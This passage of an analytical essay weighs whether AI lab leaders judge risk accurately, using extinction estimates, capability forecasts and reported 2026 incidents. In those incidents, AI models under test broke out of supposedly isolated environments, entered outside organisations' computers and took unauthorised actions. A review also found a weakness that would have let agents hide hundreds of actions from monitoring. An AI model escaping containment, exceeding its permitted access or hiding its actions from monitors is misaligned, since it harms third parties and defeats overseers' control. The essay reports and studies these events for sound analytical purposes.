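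Axios also reports a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 researchers assessed 24 risks from AI. They gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to prevent one. Catastrophe here meant anything that killed more than a million people or did $100 billion of damage, which is far less than extinction. Musk's 10% to 20% has no clear deadline, so it is unclear whether he is more or less worried than the researchers.

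Deadlines also change as people repeat these figures. In September 2026, Hubinger spoke of the next decade, which runs to 2036, but a summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "this decade". If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance by 2036 would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

### Why nobody can score these odds

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI sound scientific but have no data behind them. Her complaint is fair. We can check a weather forecaster by taking 100 days on which she gave a 10% chance of rain and seeing whether it rained on about ten of them. We cannot check extinction estimates this way because we cannot observe 100 worlds that built powerful AI.

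Waiting would help very little. Suppose one leader gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2036, another gives 1%, and a listener has no idea which of them to trust. If 2036 arrives safely, the first leader had expected that with 90% probability and the second with 99%. The listener's confidence in the calmer leader should rise from 50% to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) = 52%

If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to see that a leader who warned of it was right. Ten uneventful years would therefore be little evidence against Amodei's old estimate or for an optimist's view.

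The estimates rule out one crude version of the argument from founder research, in which laboratory leaders carry on because they haven't noticed the danger. But they can't show that the leaders have judged its size correctly. Someone who puts the risk at 15% when it is really 40% has the same optimism bias as someone who puts it at 1% when it is really 5%.

### Building it anyway

A leader who believes these odds and keeps building may overrate his own company, feel that he has to keep up with rivals, or think the benefits are worth the risk. His reaction to an industry-wide slowdown should depend on which of these is true. If he feels pressed by rivals, he should welcome it. If he trusts only his own company, he should want rivals to slow down more than his company does. If he thinks the benefits are worth the risk, he should want to keep building even if the whole industry could stop.

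Amodei's behaviour in September 2026 fits race pressure best. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* quotes his essay that month: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each laboratory with the same access as employees, and that companies agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of development. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports that Altman and Hassabis supported his proposals. But a leader gives up nothing by endorsing a joint slowdown that may never happen. Anthropic also kept preparing to sell shares to the public, while Altman ruled out a sale by OpenAI in 2026.

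There is also some sign of overplacement. When asked about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest, Amodei said that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company in the industry. Coxon had also written, of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Both remarks could be true, since the most responsible company in an industry can still be irresponsible. In that answer, Amodei cited the comparison but did not address Coxon's claim that Anthropic was not acting responsibly, although he did say that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed.

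Musk comes closest to having made a considered bet. He told The Economist that he saw no way to stop the momentum of AI, and that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it". HK01's *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類* reports an interview, recorded in August and broadcast in October, in which he said he builds AI because he can't stop the industry and would rather influence it than watch, much as he had said when he founded xAI. That reason is hard to reconcile with what he told The Economist, because if he wouldn't press the button, the lack of one can't be his main reason for building. He also endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, though someone can favour a slower pace and still oppose a halt. Altman made the same distinction on 14 September, when he wrote that slowing down doesn't mean stopping, according to OKDIARIO's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)*.

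All three explanations can be true of the same person. A leader could enter because he overrates himself, stay because he fears his rivals, and tell himself that the benefits justify it.

### Forecasts with deadlines

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do by a certain date are easier to check, because people will still be around on that date to compare them with what AI can do.

In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't specify whose code, but his own company is about the most favourable place to look. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. So even at Anthropic, AI seems to have fallen short of 90% some eight months after the later date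 he gave for it. The forecast was too fast, but it wasn't foolish, since Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025 and a sceptic who expected it to reach 20% by spring 2026 would have missed by much more. These figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't easily check how it decided which code Claude had written.

OpenAI did better against its own target. Altman announced in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026, and warned that it might fail completely. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had succeeded. The target was a goal rather than a forecast, and OpenAI decided both what an intern had to be able to do and whether its system could do it. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully had needed human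 intervention. The warning about failure counts in Altman's favour, because an overprecise person wouldn't have given one.

Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. He named no test, so nobody could formally judge the first claim, but at the end of 2025 AI systems still couldn't do many ordinary jobs. By July 2026 he expected AI to surpass the combined intelligence of humanity within roughly five years, or by about 2031, which was about two years later than he had predicted in 2024.

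Amodei and Musk both expected too much too soon, which is the kind of error we would expect from optimistic founders. But three forecasts are a small sample, and these three became famous partly because they were bold. A fair test would include every dated forecast each leader made, even the dull ones. These errors also don't show that a leader's assurances about safety are too optimistic, since expecting powerful AI too soon can make a leader more afraid of it.

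### What the laboratories believed about their tests

Judgments about safeguards are more relevant to those assurances. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models had broken into other organisations' computers while the companies were testing the models' hacking skills. The models had reached the internet from test environments that should have prevented this.

A failure like this shows overconfidence only if someone had earlier judged the environment safer than it was. Engineers who give each bridge a one-in-a-hundred chance of collapse will occasionally see one collapse without having been overconfident. So the useful evidence is what people at the companies thought before anything went wrong.

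#### OpenAI

When OpenAI disclosed the breach, it described its test environment as "highly isolated". The phrase shows how the company thought of its design, but it isn't a prediction, because OpenAI wrote it after the breach.

OpenAI's August report contains better evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June about suspicious activity, which staff traced to AI agents in a test. The staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the test. About a month earlier, another team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. The decision of 27 June is a judgment on record from before the breach, and it turned out to be wrong. OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

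But this is only one decision, and hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. If the same staff had correctly ignored 200 similar alerts that spring, they may have judged sensibly and been unlucky with this one. If they had received three alerts and dismissed them all, overconfidence would be much more likely. The staff on call also made this decision, not Altman, and nothing in the Axios account suggests that anyone asked him.

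In an August post, OpenAI explained that it had focused its monitoring on its internal use of frontier models and its main training runs because it considered these the riskiest. The breach came from an evaluation. Malmendier and Tate inferred what executives believed from the options they held, and OpenAI's choice of what to monitor similarly suggests that it thought evaluations were less dangerous. That judgment might have been right on average. A company can't watch everything equally closely, and a less dangerous activity can still be the one that goes wrong.

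#### Anthropic

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. This put Anthropic's belief in writing, though the company did not intend it as a forecast. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the test environment, and neither company knew. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the false belief lasted about three months.

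This belief was mistaken, and nobody had checked it carefully enough. It is less clear that anyone was overconfident in the psychologists' sense, though the distinction didn't matter to the people whose computers the models entered. A person who copies "no internet access" from one set of instructions to the next may never have asked himself how sure he was, and so may have had no sense of confidence at all.

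The number of tests makes the judgment harder still. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them. Suppose that an engineer had put the chance of a breach at one in 50,000 for each run, and was exactly right. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one breach in the whole set would have been

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)<sup>141,006</sup> = 94%

A leader can accurately call any single run extremely safe even when the programme as a whole is almost certain to cause harm, so it helps to ask how many times the company will repeat the procedure.

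Anthropic's later assessment of the incidents is a clearer example of a judgment that didn't last. On 30 July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mainly with the set-up of the test rather than with the models. It also listed several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, nearly all of them flattering to Anthropic. For example, OpenAI's models had forced their way out, while Claude had gone through an open path, which is reassuring about Claude but not about whoever left the path open.

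A month later, Anthropic found more fault with the models. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes the company's view that the incidents reflected an operational security failure and also two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe.

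Anthropic's official ratings moved in the same direction. In the system cards it publishes with new models, it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in July 2026 to "low" in September.

Each of these revisions raised the estimate of danger, as one would expect if the company had started out too calm. But the revisions could also have innocent explanations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident on 4 August, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions during the institute's own testing. Anthropic therefore had evidence in August that it had lacked in July, and its July post had promised updates. The ratings "very low" and "low" also have no numbers attached, and a newer, more capable model could deserve a higher rating even if the old rating had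 been right. A downward revision would have been reassuring, since an unbiased judge should be surprised in both directions, but three or four related revisions in two months are too few to establish a bias.

These cases can't yet test the prediction that leaders underrate the risks they feel they control more than they underrate the risks that come from others. Anthropic judged its own incidents more kindly than OpenAI's, but nobody had asked either company beforehand how likely such an incident was at the other.

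### Pauses and calls to slow down

The fourth premise of the argument from founder research is that nothing else corrects the bias. After the breaches, both companies did things that overconfident people find hard.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, when it found the first suspicious records. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and moved 150 engineers to work mainly on security. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, though OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic was still holding back some high-risk parts until someone could review them or improve the monitoring.

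OpenAI also paused training. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the pause on 18 August, along with the company's new security rules. In September, Altman told Fortune that he would pause development or stop it altogether if he had to, whatever his investors thought. Late that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

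These steps cost money and took time, so they are better evidence of what leaders believe than interviews are. They compare well with the behaviour of the Canadian inventors, about half of whom carried on after an expert told them to stop. But the laboratories stopped only after accidents, whereas the inventors had received nothing more than advice. Conscience was also not the only possible motive. By late August, the attorney general of Alabama had sent OpenAI a subpoena about the breach, and a company under subpoena has good reason to look careful.

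The new rules also didn't prevent another escape. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused the training of its most capable models. It had restarted some of its work in August under safeguards it judged adequate. The September escape is only modest evidence against that judgment, because the access was limited and the staff caught it.

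This time OpenAI tested its defences before resuming training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws. The company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Trying to break a safeguard is a good remedy for overconfidence in it, because the result doesn't depend on how confident anyone is. OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

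On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, published a pilot review they had done at OpenAI earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, as part of a review that began after the July breach.

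Accidents and outside reviews do correct these leaders, at least in part. Embarrassing accidents led to pauses, and reviewers found weaknesses that OpenAI then said it had fixed. The Utah founders, by contrast, saw their own forecasting errors every month and stayed as overconfident as before. But the laboratory leaders were corrected by accidents small enough to learn from. Altman reportedly called the July breach the first safety incident that he had felt viscerally, which suggests that one incident affected him more than years of reading about such risks.

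### How much a leader's word is worth

When a leader says that a system is safe, how much a listener should trust the claim depends on how often the leader would say the same of an unsafe system.

Suppose that a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Let *h* be the chance that the leader calls it safe if it is safe, and *m* the chance that he calls it safe if it is unsafe. After he has called it safe, the probability that it really is safe is

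*h* / (*h* + *m*)

A badly biased leader might call a safe system safe 95% of the time and an unsafe one safe 80% of the time. His reassurance raises the probability of safety from 50% to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

He has told the listener almost nothing, because he would probably have said the same thing whether or not the system was safe. If he called only 20% of unsafe systems safe, his reassurance would raise the probability that the system is safe to 83%.

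The biased leader's admissions of danger are much more informative than his reassurances. He admits danger in 20% of unsafe systems but only 5% of safe ones, so when he does admit it, the odds are four to one that the system is dangerous. His bias makes these warnings rare, but a listener who dismissed everything he said because founders are overconfident would lose the most useful information he gives.

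A leader's warning is weaker evidence of danger if he also has reasons to exaggerate, perhaps to make his product sound powerful. Suppose he raises false alarms about 15% of safe systems instead of 5%.

| Leader | Calls an unsafe system safe | Calls a safe system unsafe | Chance of safety after a reassurance | Chance of danger after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less biased | 20% | 5% | 83% | 94% |
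| Biased towards reassurance | 80% | 5% | 54% | 80% |
| Biased, and also raises false alarms | 80% | 15% | 52% | 57% |

All of these rates are invented. The biased leader makes so few true admissions that even a few more false alarms make an admission much weaker evidence, so it matters whether a warning harms the speaker's own interests. Anthropic's statement that its own checks had missed severe misalignment makes its product look worse, so the statement is unlikely to be advertising. A general remark that AI might end the world does a leader less harm and may even impress investors.

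The errors of Altman, Amodei and Musk are unlikely to be independent, so a listener should not multiply their warnings together. If three biased leaders, each as described in the middle row, independently admitted danger in the same system, the odds would be 64 to one, but the warnings from these three are much weaker evidence than that.

Nobody knows the real rates for any laboratory leader. Estimating them would require a record of what the leader or his staff said about each safeguard before testing it, including the many safeguards that held. The reports on the 2026 breaches describe the failures in detail but contain very few of the judgments made beforehand.
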